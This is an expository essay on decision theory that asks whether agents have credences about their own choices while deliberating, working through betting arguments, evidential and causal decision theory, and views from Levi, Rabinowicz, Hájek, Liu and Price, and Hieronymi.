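# Choosing and Predicting One's Own Choice in Decision Theory

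## What it means to choose and what it means to expect a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among her options, given what she believes and wants. Its standard rule is to take the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. To apply the rule, she needs a list of her options. She often also has an opinion about which one she will take, and philosophers disagree about what role that opinion has in her reasoning. They disagree most sharply about problems in which somebody predicts her choice and acts on the prediction before she chooses. In Newcomb's problem, the best known of these, the contents of a box depend on such a prediction. One proposed explanation of the difficulty is that people confuse what they are likely to choose with what they are able to choose.

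Suppose a club tennis player has drawn the national champion in the first round and tells a friend, "I am going to lose." She is predicting. If she had taken a gambler's money to lose, she could use the same words to announce a decision. Grammar does not separate the two uses, as *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* illustrates with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam." Most people feel the difference at once, but Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, denied that this intuitive grasp could be the foundation of a philosophical account of expressing an intention. The player's grounds for the prediction are rankings and past scores, while her grounds for the decision are the money and what she thinks of cheating.

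An *option* is something an agent can bring about by deciding to, whether or not she is likely to do so. Throwing the match is an option for the honest version of the player, since she need only decide to serve into the net until it is over. Being outplayed is not an option, although she is 90 per cent sure that it will happen.

A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A player's *option-credence* in throwing a match, P(A), is her credence, while she is still deciding, that she will throw it. If she knows she is honest, P(A) might be 0.001. Her *conditional credence*, P(S|A), is her credence that the world is in state S on the supposition that she takes A. If S is the state in which she is banned from the sport, P(S|A) might be 0.3.

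Nothing about the 0.001 stops her from serving into the net. Nor does it make the ban unlikely on the supposition that she cheats. Probability theory defines the conditional credence as a ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives as

P(S|A) = P(S and A) / P(A), where P(A) is not 0.

With P(A) at 0.001, her credence that she both cheats and gets a ban is 0.0003, and the ratio of that credence to P(A) is 0.3. If a large bribe raised P(A) to 0.5 without changing how vigilant the officials are, the joint credence would rise to 0.15 and the ratio would still be 0.3. The ratio is undefined only when P(A) is exactly zero, and even then she would still be able to cheat.

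A person can also control whether an event happens without controlling their rational credence that it will. Gallow (2021), in a draft on deciding with foreknowledge, argues that our intuitions about the value of a choice can mislead us in such cases.

### What counts as an option

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) starts from Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about things in our power. "In our power" has several senses, and *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) uses two examples to identify the one that decision theory needs. Someone who falls out of a helicopter hits the ground whatever she believes or wants, whereas the way a hiker turns at a junction depends on her beliefs and desires and on how they combine into a decision. Schwarz calls a decision available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. An agent can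 do something, in the relevant sense, if some available decision would lead her to do it.

This definition does not depend on how likely an act is. The honest player meets it because she would throw the match if she wanted the money badly enough, even if she is very unlikely to do so. Her choice can also be predictable. Schwarz points out that AI researchers apply decision theory to artificial agents while assuming that the agents' actions are predictable from their architecture and inputs.

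The definition is imprecise because Schwarz leaves open what counts as a "possible variation", and asks whether a person with severe arachnophobia could want to touch the spider on the wall. Her credence that she will touch it is close to zero, and she might reasonably take her long record of avoiding spiders as evidence that she can't. So a tiny option-credence and an inability may have the same source. They are still different, and the inference to inability would be plainly bad in the tennis player's case.

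A further difficulty is that an agent can decide on an act and then fail to perform it. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, imagines choosing between going to a film and staying home with a book, when the only way to the cinema is a bus and there is a 50 per cent chance of a bus strike. If, for illustration, the film has a value of 10, the book 6 and a wasted wait at the bus stop 0, then the expected value of going to the film is 10, because the average includes only outcomes in which one actually goes. The expected value of *trying* to go is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than the value of staying home. Pollock does not think that evaluating attempts fully repairs the theory, since an agent may be unable even to try. He eventually evaluates conditional policies instead of actions.

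Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, takes an agent's options to be the decisions she can make now. In his example, a hiker named Jane reaches a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can get across. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back, but the rule of highest expected value would require her to ford the creek if fording it were one of her options. Deciding to ford the creek is a better candidate for an option, because its expected value includes the chance that the current sweeps her away.

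Another of Hedden's cases is closer to the confusion at issue. A professor is invited to write an article for a prestigious volume. He is able to accept and write it, which would be the best outcome, but he believes that if he accepts he will procrastinate and never write it, which would be the worst. Hedden concludes that the professor ought to decide to decline. The professor's expectation about his own conduct rightly matters here, but it is a conditional credence that the article will go unwritten, given that he decides to accept, and not his option-credence in accepting. Even if he were 99 per cent sure that vanity would make him accept, declining would be just as open to him and just as advisable.

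Some accounts of deciding do let beliefs limit which decisions a person can make. On Michael Bratman's account, as Hedden describes it, you cannot decide to do something if you believe your decision would be ineffective, so the professor cannot decide to accept and write. Hedden contrasts this with a more permissive view he finds in Anscombe's work, on which a prisoner on the way to interrogation can decide not to betray his comrades even though he knows he will. Bratman's restriction concerns beliefs about what would happen after a decision, so a low credence that one will make the decision does not rule it out.

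Hedden and Schwarz both discuss a case of outside interference in which a demon, borrowed from Harry Frankfurt, monitors your brain and strikes you down if you are about to make a certain decision. You cannot make that decision, whatever you believe, and both philosophers prefer to place such cases outside decision theory. Unlike the demon, a predictor who only forecasts what you will decide does not block any decision.

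Schwarz thinks that decisions are nearly the right things to treat as options, but that ordinary descriptions of them are inadequate. In an example he takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a practised marksman has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different ways of holding his rifle and could not name the one he is choosing. Another problem is that in standard models an agent who chooses an option becomes certain of it, yet she could be wrong about almost anything, including exactly what she has just decided.

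Schwarz's solution can be illustrated with a robot. One signal to its motors normally moves it to the left, though a slippery floor or a glass wall can prevent the movement. Schwarz adds a special element for that signal to the robot's probability function, a tag that does not describe anything. The robot might assign a probability of 90 per cent to moving left and 10 per cent to staying put, conditional on the tag, and it can revise these figures as it learns. He proposes modelling human agents in the same way. The agent deliberates over these tags, which are Schwarz's "virtual" option propositions. When she selects one, she becomes certain of it and the matching internal control state occurs, but what happens next in the world remains a matter of probability.

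The model thus represents what the agent selects separately from what she predicts will follow. It still allows option-credences, because the tags belong to a probability function and can have probabilities, though Schwarz allows that one might not want to call these "credences". He suggests that the model might vindicate the popular intuition that deliberators must treat their choices as interventions from outside the natural order, but leaves the question for another occasion.

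For most practical purposes, Schwarz accepts ordinary descriptions of options, such as "turning left", which rarely change the verdict. The description matters when the agent is unsure that she will carry out what she decides, because "I probably won't do it" can then express two different doubts. She may doubt that her decision would take effect, which belongs in the expected value of deciding, as the bus strike does. Or she may doubt that she will decide that way, which concerns P(A) and does not lower the option's value. When the gap between deciding and doing is large enough to matter, it is safer to treat the decision as the option.

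### Evidential and causal expected value

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule to take the option with the highest expected value conditional on taking it. Writing V(A, S) for the value of taking option A in state S, the agent computes

EDT: expected value of A = sum over S of P(S|A) × V(A, S).

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule to take the option with the best expected effects, holding fixed one's credences about what the option cannot influence. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to David Lewis, the states are complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does, and she computes

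CDT: expected value of A = sum over S of P(S) × V(A, S), where S is outside her influence.

In many ordinary decisions the two rules agree. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She assigns these values:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

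She is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she doesn't. Under EDT, studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

CDT requires states that her choice does not influence, which rules out "pass" and "fail". Three suitable states are that she passes either way (credence 0.2), that she passes only if she studies (0.7), and that she fails either way (0.1). These credences fit the chapter's figures if studying never makes anyone fail and if her choice is no evidence about which of the three is true. Studying is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, as before.

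Her option-credence did not enter either calculation. Her overall credence in passing is 0.235 if she is 5 per cent likely to study and 0.865 if she is 95 per cent likely to, but the values 0.1 and −0.6 are the same in both cases. A lazy student who says "I'll probably fail, so why study?" is using the overall credence of 0.235, which should not enter the calculation.

Now suppose the numbers stay the same but studying makes no difference to the result. Talent alone decides who passes, and talented students happen to be the ones who like to study, so the student is 90 per cent confident that she has talent if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she doesn't. Under EDT the figures are still 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, so she should study. Under CDT talent is a state that she cannot influence. Not studying is better by 4 if she has talent and by 6 if she lacks it, so she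 should not study.

If this second student studies because of what studying would indicate about her talent, she is using *acausal reasoning*, which means counting in favour of an option something that accompanies it but that it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls an act "auspicious" if it is a sign of good things and "efficacious" if it produces them. The page *acausal trade* describes a more elaborate example from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, and a player who asks receives it only if nobody else does. Each player assumes that the others reason as she does, and so asks with a probability of one in twenty.

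EDT and CDT disagree about whether acausal reasoning is a mistake. Even if it is, it doesn't confuse what someone is likely to do with what they are able to do. The student who studies because it would be good news relies on P(S|A), and she never doubts that she could do otherwise.

Her option-credence does affect the CDT figures, however. Her credence that she has talent is an average of 0.9 and 0.2, weighted by her credences that she will and won't study. If she is 10 per cent likely to study, it is 0.27, and CDT favours not studying by 5.46. If she is 50 per cent likely to study, it is 0.55, and the lead shrinks to 4.9. CDT recommends not studying in both cases because not studying is better whether or not she has talent. In a problem where one option is better in one state and its rival is better in the other, a change in P(A) alone can reverse what CDT recommends. Such a change cannot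 reverse what EDT recommends so long as the conditional credences stay fixed and no option-credence reaches zero.

### The confusion claim

The *confusion claim* about a given paradox is that it comes from treating how likely you are to choose something as if it settled whether you can. One commenter on the forum post *Newcomb's Paradox Explained* reasons this way, denying that the player can still choose whether to take the second box once the predictor has made the prediction, and arguing in part that such a choice would contradict the set-up. On Schwarz's account of ability there is no contradiction, because the player's ability depends on whether other beliefs and desires would have led her to decide differently. A reliable forecast is evidence only of what she will very probably decide given the beliefs and desires she has.

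Finding the confusion in a comment thread does not show that the paradox rests on it, since better arguments for the same conclusion may not need the bad step. Three questions put the claim to the test in each case:

1. Does the puzzling argument rely on whether A is an option, on P(A), or on P(S|A)?
2. Does the verdict change when P(A) varies and every P(S|A) stays fixed?
3. Does the puzzle remain once we keep the three apart?

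The confusion claim holds for a case if the argument moves from a low P(A) to the conclusion that A is unavailable, and the puzzle disappears when we block that move. It fails if the argument uses P(S|A) throughout and EDT and CDT still disagree at the end, as they do about the student and her talent. A verdict that shifts with P(A) is harder to interpret. The shift may result from the confusion, but a follower of CDT can also use P(A) explicitly to calculate P(S) without doubting that every option is available. Anyone who accepts Isaac Levi's crowding-out thesis, that an agent cannot rationally have credences about which option she will choose while she deliberates, will say that there was no P(A) to vary.

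## A bet on what you are about to choose

Philosophers often measure a credence by looking at bets. Frank Ramsey, who set out the first systematic theory of degrees of belief in 1926, held that the strength of a person's belief is roughly the extent to which she is prepared to act on it, and betting is a simple way of acting on a belief. A person's *betting rate* for an event is the highest price she would pay for a ticket that pays out if the event happens, divided by what the ticket pays. If she would pay at most 45 pence for a ticket that pays a pound if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.45, and by this measure so is her credence. Betting rates are a fair guide to what people believe about rain or horse races, but a very poor guide to what a person who is still choosing believes she will do.

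Suppose a diner is choosing between the fish, which is worth 10 to her, and the lamb, which is worth 9. A friend offers her a ticket that pays 5 if she orders the fish, with money and enjoyment measured on the same scale. If she buys it at price p and orders the fish, she gets 10 + 5 − p. She would get 10 without the ticket, so it is worth buying at any price below 5. Suppose instead that the ticket pays 5 if she orders the lamb. Buying it and ordering the lamb would give her 9 + 5 − p, which is more than 10 at any price below 4. Her betting rates are therefore 5/5 = 1 for the fish and 4/5 = 0.8 for the lamb. She will order exactly one of the two, so her credences should add up to 1, but the betting rates add up to 1.8.

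Someone whose betting rates break the rules of probability is normally vulnerable to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses her money whatever happens. The diner is not vulnerable to one. If she buys the fish ticket first, the lamb ticket is then worth nothing to her. If she buys the lamb ticket first, she will then pay at most 1 for the fish ticket. Either way, she spends less than 5 in all and collects 5.

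She would sell the tickets as readily as buy them. If her friend pays her 3 for a promise to hand over 5 if she orders the fish, she can order the lamb and end up with 12. If she buys the fish ticket for 3 and orders the fish, she also ends up with 12. She can profit from either side of the bet at the same price because she decides which side wins, whereas nobody can expect to do that with a bet on rain. The waiter's betting rates, unlike hers, measure what he believes. If he has seen her order the fish on 19 visits out of 20, he might pay up to 4.75 for the fish ticket and 0.25 for the lamb ticket, which gives rates of 0.95 and 0.05.

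Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the problem to Ramsey's method. An offer to pay someone for choosing an option adds a reward to that option, so her response can show what she prefers but not what she expects to do. Ramsey seems to have understood this. He wrote in 1929 that a person can have a degree of belief in a result, given an act, without any definite degree of belief in the act, since she can make the act true or false.

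### Spohn's and Levi's betting arguments

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a person has no credences about the acts she is choosing between. Levi came to the same view and gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. On the weak thesis, a person who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and on the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, slightly corrected the weak thesis to require that she regard every option as a serious possibility, which she can do even at probability 0 if she has infinitely many options. For Levi, both versions concern only what she is choosing now, so the diner may think at breakfast that she will probably order the fish that evening.

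Spohn argues that a person's willingness to bet on her own act depends on her net gain, not on the odds. The diner needs a net gain of more than 1 from the lamb ticket to make up for missing the fish. She would refuse a ticket that costs 4.20 and pays 5 but take one that costs 45 and pays 50, at worse odds. If she had a credence that she would order the lamb, there would be one ratio of price to payout above which she refused every ticket, but no such ratio exists.

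As Rabinowicz points out, the argument assumes that she is certain to order the dish she has bet on. Suppose instead that she is 90 per cent confident of ordering the fish whatever tickets she holds, because she has surprised herself before. Her evening has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9 without the ticket and 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 9 − p = 14.4 − p with it. She should therefore pay up to 4.50, which is 0.9 × 5, so her betting rate now matches her credence. Spohn needs her to be certain that she will act rationally, but if she can also work out what is rational, she is certain what she will do, which contradicts the weak thesis that forms part of Spohn's position.

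Rabinowicz therefore rebuilds the argument without the certainty. Offering the diner a ticket on the lamb makes her more likely to order it, and she knows this, so the offer changes the credence it is supposed to measure. But the same reasoning would rule out credences about future choices, because a ticket on tomorrow's dinner gives her a motive tomorrow. People need credences about their future choices, as Rabinowicz shows with a game in which the first player can stop, which gives each player 9, or pass the move to a partner. If the partner passes it back, the first player can secure 10 for each of them, and every other ending gives them nothing. Passing makes sense only if the first player expects to choose well at the end.

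Rabinowicz considers defending credences about future choices by imagining that the diner forgets each ticket as soon as she buys it, so that it gives her no motive when she orders. This works for a ticket on tomorrow's dinner, but not for one on tonight's order if she buys the ticket and orders in a single choice, because she has no time to forget. He therefore grants that a deliberator has no ordinary betting rates for her current options. He concludes that credences need not correspond to betting rates, which seems right.

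Rabinowicz thinks a stranger kind of bet could still measure an option-credence in principle. The diner commits herself to buying or selling the fish ticket at a set price, with no idea which her friend will demand. The commitment gives her no motive to prefer either dish. Suppose her credence that she will order the fish is 0.9, and she judges the commitment by the lower of its two expected values. She then accepts only at a price of 4.50. At a price of 4, buying has an expected gain of 0.50, but selling has an expected loss of 0.50. He admits that people are rarely so ignorant of what the other side will ask for. The result also depends on a particular rule for choosing under ignorance, and under Levi's own rule she would decline.

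Levi's betting argument aims instead to show that option-credences would make the rules of rational choice vacuous. He starts from the premise that if a person is certain she will not take an option, it is not available to her, even if she believes that taking it is in her causal power. He then offers the diner the fish ticket at any price up to 5. Since ordering the fish with the ticket is never worse than ordering it without, her betting rate for the fish is 1. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will order the fish, so the lamb is not available to her. The same would happen in every decision, so the rule "take the best option" would never exclude an available option. Levi thinks such a rule must sometimes exclude one, so he gives up option-credences.

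Rabinowicz objects that someone can be willing to buy the ticket and order the fish without being willing to buy the ticket considered on its own. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate, but if she has any doubt that she will swerve, she should not be willing to accelerate. Levi replies that the diner cannot have such doubts, because buying the ticket and ordering the fish is one option, and she must be certain of carrying out any option she chooses. If she considered the ticket on its own, she would be treating her dinner as something outside her control, and Levi does not object to her having credences about what she will order in that situation.

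Levi is right that buying the ticket and ordering are a single choice, but this supports Rabinowicz's conclusion at least as well as Levi's. The price she will pay for the ticket then depends on how good the fish is, which explains why it doesn't measure a belief. Levi's method also gives conflicting results. He infers that her credence in ordering the lamb is 0 because her credence in ordering the fish is 1, but offering her the lamb ticket separately gives 0.8 for the lamb.

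By 2007 Levi was describing his argument as conditional on the assumption that credences and betting rates coincide, and he wrote that he had always intended it that way. He also denied having claimed that a deliberator with option-credences must be incoherent. He objected that such credences are a "useless epiphenomenon" of deliberation, a by-product that has no effect on it.

### Whether option-credences have any use

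Spohn had made the same complaint in 1977. He saw no sense in attributing to a decision maker probabilities for her own acts, because she picks the act she likes most, however probable it is. Levi adds that the role of a credence in deliberation is to help calculate expected values. If option-credences cannot do that, he sees no reason for a deliberator to have them.

The two standard decision rules seem to support this. The EDT formula does not contain P(A), and neither does the CDT formula as James Joyce (2009) writes it in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. Joyce had already argued against Levi in 2002 that nothing in CDT forces an agent to predict her own acts. He also objected that Levi relied on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and the example of the diner's two tickets supports that objection.

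An option-credence can enter by a side door, however. Take the student for whom studying is only a sign of talent, and whose credence that she has talent is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Suppose her overall credence that she has talent is 0.55. Then simple algebra fixes her option-credence:

P(study) = (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5.

EDT uses the 0.9 and the 0.2, and CDT uses the 0.55. Neither set of figures determines P(study) by itself, but the three together do, so an agent who has all three also has an option-credence. Spohn and Levi accept that if she has no credence about whether she will study, she cannot have one about her talent either, so long as her choice is evidence about it. Joyce is right that CDT does not mention option-credences, but a follower of CDT who also knows what her choice would indicate will find it hard to avoid them.

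Rabinowicz gives three answers to the complaint of uselessness. First, a useless credence may do no harm. The diner had good evidence at breakfast that she would order the fish, and opening the menu gives her no reason to discard it. Second, option-credences can save time. If she has never ordered the tripe and it does not look appealing tonight, she need not read the description. Third, he thinks option-credences help explain why some deliberation is unstable, as in Death in Damascus, a problem in which leaning towards one option makes the other look better. Spohn replied in private correspondence that decision theory is not a theory of how people deliberate, so these uses lie outside it.

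That response protects decision theory but weakens the crowding-out thesis, because a person can use a credence to decide what to think about even if decision theory has no place for it. One reply in the literature on representation theorems, which derive credences and values from preferences, is that decision theories leave out many attitudes people obviously have. In the statistician L. J. Savage's theory, for example, the agent has credences about the states of the world but does not value the states themselves. Yet people do prefer some states to others. They would rather live in a world without earthquakes, even if this affects none of their choices.

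Joyce agrees with Spohn and Levi on a more important point. He wrote in 2002 that it is always fallacious to reason from "I am likely to do A" to "I should do A", or from "I am unlikely to do A" to "I should not do A". So the waiter's 0.95 gives the diner no reason to order the fish. The argument from uselessness establishes this, but it leaves open whether she also has a credence of 0.95 that she will order it.

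### What a gap in one's credences would cost

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives another argument against the crowding-out thesis. He says it would create gaps in a rational person's credences every time she deliberated. Bayesian theory treats beliefs as probabilities and explains how they should change with evidence, and he argues that its foundations do not allow such gaps. For example, a credence conditional on A is defined by dividing by P(A), so without P(A) it is undefined. EDT would then have no conditional credences to use.

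This particular damage can be repaired. Ramsey's 1929 remark already allows a credence in a result given an act without a credence in the act, and Rabinowicz makes the idea precise. A person's credences may have gaps as long as someone could fill them in without breaking the rules of probability. The second student can keep both of her conditional credences about her talent while having no credence about whether she will study, because any value of P(study) between 0 and 1 would be consistent with them. But she gives up the ratio as a definition of conditional credence.

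Liu and Price (2019) quote and answer further objections from Hájek in *Heart of DARCness*. One concerns how credences change over time. On the standard Bayesian account, a person changes her credences by *conditionalisation*. When she learns something, her new credence in any claim is her old credence in it conditional on what she has learned. If the crowding-out thesis is true, the diner's credence that she will order the fish vanishes when she starts to deliberate and reappears when she has decided, and conditionalisation explains neither change. Another objection is that the gap would spread to other claims. A man deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, could not have any credence that she will worry.

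The thesis also conflicts with the Reflection Principle, according to which your credence now should equal the credence you expect to have later. Suppose that at noon Hájek is 50 per cent confident that he will choose red wine at dinner, and he knows that he will be deliberating about the wine at seven o'clock. If the thesis is true, he will have no credence about that choice at seven, so there will be no later credence for his present one to equal.

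Liu and Price reply that gaps like these are familiar. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 per cent confident, and nobody can yet say what her new credence will be. Conditionalisation does not explain how her old credence lapsed, because it describes the result of an update and not the time an update takes. An airport arrivals board has the same kind of gap while its flaps are turning. Liu and Price conclude that if deciding is also a way of updating one's beliefs, it will produce the same harmless gaps in any mind that takes time to think.

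This is a good answer to the charge that gaps are disastrous, but it does not show that deliberators have them. Marple may still remember her old 75 per cent, marked as out of date, and Liu and Price admit that whether to call it a credence is partly a question of terminology. The two cases also differ, because Marple has new evidence about the butler, while the diner does not gain evidence about her order just by opening the menu. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference, and they need a separate argument for why deciding should displace the credence.

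Rabinowicz mentions a milder possibility, that the diner may still have access to her credence when thinking about what is true but do without it when choosing. A comment from Howard Sobel makes this plausible. If someone interrupted our deliberation to ask what we thought we would do, we could turn to that question and find that we already had an opinion, and it would be odd to say that the question had created it.

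### Freedom and first-person thinking

Some defenders of the crowding-out thesis base it on freedom. Rabinowicz traces the idea to Kant, who thought we can see an action either as an event in nature or as something done freely. If prediction belongs to the first view and deliberation to the second, a person cannot do both at once. Spohn thought that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things under one's control.

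The waiter is a problem for any simple version of this argument, because he has a credence about what the diner will order and this doesn't make her any less free. Hájek makes the same point about a bookmaker who takes bets on what someone will do, and asks why that person's own credence about what she will do should be any different. She even seems better placed to judge than the bookmaker, since she has access to her own intentions and he does not.

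Liu and Price think she is different, because of what philosophers call the *transparency* of first-person thought. Someone who is asked whether she believes that it is raining looks out of the window, treating the question about her belief as a question about the weather. If asked whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she would search her memory instead. Richard Moran argued in 2001 that people ordinarily come to know their present beliefs by making up their minds about the subject, rather than by collecting evidence about themselves. He extended the point to action. Someone who wonders "What am I going to do?" while she is deciding considers the merits of her options, and she learns what she will do by deciding.

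Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to have toast tomorrow. He can answer the first question by ordering and the second by predicting. After a week of wrong predictions, the exasperated owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to have it today. The extra question is strange because, while he is deciding, he can answer it in the usual first-person manner only by deciding about the toast.

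Liu and Price think the sound core of the crowding-out thesis is that a person who is settling what to do cannot also settle it by weighing evidence about herself. They do not deny that she may have other states that people call credences. They allow tentative inclinations, because she reaches those by deliberating, and a credence she stored before she began. They also allow a phone that predicts her choices, though they doubt that the phone is part of the agent who is choosing.

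Liu and Price use the same distinctions to argue that Joyce and Levi scarcely disagree. Joyce treats a half-formed intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, so he says that deliberators have credences about their options. (The next section discusses his view that such beliefs can help make themselves true.) But he also holds that a deliberator may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, which Liu and Price regard as the crowding-out thesis in different words. They are probably right about the two men's views of good reasoning. It is less clear that the dispute with Hájek and Rabinowicz is verbal. The guest may know that he has ordered toast on six mornings out of seven. Transparency explains why he should not consult that record instead of making up his mind, but not why he would stop believing that he will probably order toast again. *Self Prediction in Practical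 Reasoning* (2020) similarly concludes that an idea like transparency, properly understood, does not rule out every use of self-prediction in deliberation.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova replies to Hájek with cases in which acting on a decision is hard. In her main example, taken from Berislav Marušić, someone is thinking of running a marathon, which requires months of training, and he has kept only about 30 per cent of his past exercise resolutions. He seems to ignore his evidence if he believes that he will keep this one, but if he believes that he will probably give up, it is hard to see how he can sincerely resolve to run.

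Vavova compares him with someone who is sure to keep training but can run only if he wins a place in a lottery, where his chance is also 30 per cent. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first man can decide to keep training, while the second cannot decide to win the lottery. If the first man treats his record like lottery odds, he is mistaken about what is up to him, and that mistake may ensure that he fails. Hájek's point about the bookmaker does not count against her view, because the bookmaker is not deciding whether to train.

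Vavova does not conclude that the man should ignore his record. A smoker who knows how hard it is to quit can ask friends for support and avoid trying in a stressful month. But she thinks deliberation "complicates" prediction, so that the same figure has a different significance for the person who is deciding. She leaves the details open. Perhaps he should be more confident of success than the 30 per cent chance warrants, though this would break the widely accepted principle that credences should match known chances. Or perhaps he should treat the figure as a less reliable estimate than the lottery odds.

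Vavova's puzzle is real, but it is mostly not about option-credences. All the man can do today is resolve to train. The 30 per cent is his credence that he will keep training, given that he resolves to, much like the professor's credence that he will procrastinate if he accepts an invitation to write. Levi and Rabinowicz both allow credences of that kind. Vavova finds easy choices, such as which wine to order, too simple to be troubling, but the crowding-out thesis is easiest to test on them because nothing comes between the decision and the act.

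### What follows for the confusion claim

Levi thinks the strong thesis disposes of puzzles about predictors. People often describe the predictor in Newcomb's problem by giving, for each of the two options, the probability that the agent chooses it given that he has predicted it. To work out how likely a prediction is given her choice, she also needs a credence about what he predicted. That credence and the two probabilities together determine her option-credences. From this and the strong thesis, Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, so described, is not a proper decision problem. Joyce (2007) disagrees in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, arguing that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions.

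Even if the strong thesis were true, EDT and CDT would still disagree. The student who regards studying as a sign of talent would have no credence about whether she will study or whether she has talent. But she could keep the conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.2, which Levi's approach permits, and under EDT she should still study. Under CDT she should still not study, because not studying is better whether or not she has talent. Neither recommendation depends on an option-credence. CDT would fail to give advice only in problems where the better option depends on a state about which the agent can have no credence.

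The thesis is also awkward for anyone who blames paradoxes on confusing likelihood with ability, because a deliberator with no credences about which option she will choose could not mistake a low credence for an inability. The more modest claim about transparency fits that diagnosis better, because the marathon runner can have an accurate opinion of his own record and still mistakenly treat it as a limit on what he can decide. On this view, varying P(A) is a legitimate test in the cases that follow, since P(A) can stand for a credence the agent had when she began deliberating or for her present inclination.

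Levi's argument about the rules of rational choice depends on a step that is a mistake according to the confusion claim. He infers from a person's certainty that she will not take an option that the option is unavailable to her. He makes this inference only when she is certain, and he grants that the act may remain in her causal power. But on Schwarz's account of ability, a diner who is certain she will order the fish can still order the lamb, because she would order it if she wanted it more. The rule "take the best option" would then exclude a dish she could have ordered, and Levi would have no reason to give up her option-credences.

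## A decision you already expect to make

According to Levi, a diner who is certain that she will order the fish no longer has the lamb as an option. If he were right, nobody could decide to do something they were already certain they would do. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that people can make such decisions without being irrational.

Hieronymi begins with the difference between predicting a loss and deciding to lose. A tennis player and her coach can both ask whether she will lose, but only the player can settle whether to lose. For Hieronymi, the questions differ because evidence bears on the first, while considerations for or against losing bear on the second.

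She uses an extreme example to show that a prediction cannot replace a decision. A team of neuroscientists has put a chip in a volunteer's brain that lets them control her thoughts. They tell her they will send her for a walk around campus at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will walk, but the prediction does not get her out of her chair. If the chip merely moved her legs, she would not be walking intentionally. To make her walk intentionally, the neuroscientists have to make her decide to walk, and she will then walk because she sees something in favour of it, such as the sunshine.

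The volunteer can still use her prediction when she decides. She might set off early because the chip will make her walk sooner or later and she is tired of waiting. The tennis player might throw the match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength. But neither treats the likelihood of an option as a reason to choose it. The volunteer is predicting a later decision, and the player is predicting how the match would go if she tried to win.

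### Certain but not impervious

In Hieronymi's best example, a woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her closest friend is confident that she will, and the woman trusts her friend's judgement, so she is confident too. She may make a few plans on that basis. But she has not decided, because she does not yet see the reasons for adopting the way her friend expects her to.

It matters that the woman relies on her friend's word. If she predicted her choice by going through the reasons that would move her, she might make up her mind in the process, and a critic could say that her certainty came from having decided. Because she relies on her friend instead, she is certain before she decides. Hieronymi thinks she need not suspend this certainty to decide. As she slowly comes to see the reasons for adopting, she will only grow more confident that her friend knows her well.

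The woman would be mistaken to think that, since she is certain to adopt, she has nothing left to decide. Hieronymi explains the mistake by distinguishing outcomes that are certain from outcomes that are *impervious*, meaning that a person's decisions will not affect them. Suppose a patient has a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of turning into a terminal illness, whatever he does. It is uncertain whether he will become ill, but it would be unreasonable for him to deliberate about whether to become ill, and he should plan around the risk instead. The adoption is certain but not impervious, since it depends on the woman's decision. She is certain of it only because she is certain how she will decide.

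A decision requires an open future only in the sense that the future depends on the decision, which is compatible with being certain what the decision will be. An opponent might object that a person who is deciding must see two possible futures, and that a future cannot be both open and certain. Hieronymi agrees that any decision answers a yes-or-no question. But someone can settle whether twice two is four without seriously considering that it is not, and a parent can decide to reassure a child without picturing a future in which she doesn't.

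A further example is less convincing. A woman who keeps skipping her morning walk pays the neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to walk at 7:30 every day. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, though she is still confident that they will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes. Hieronymi finds nothing strained in this. But if she has decided to stay on the couch all morning, then, unlike the woman who trusts her friend, she intends for a while to do something she is confident she will not do. Many philosophers think that is irrational.

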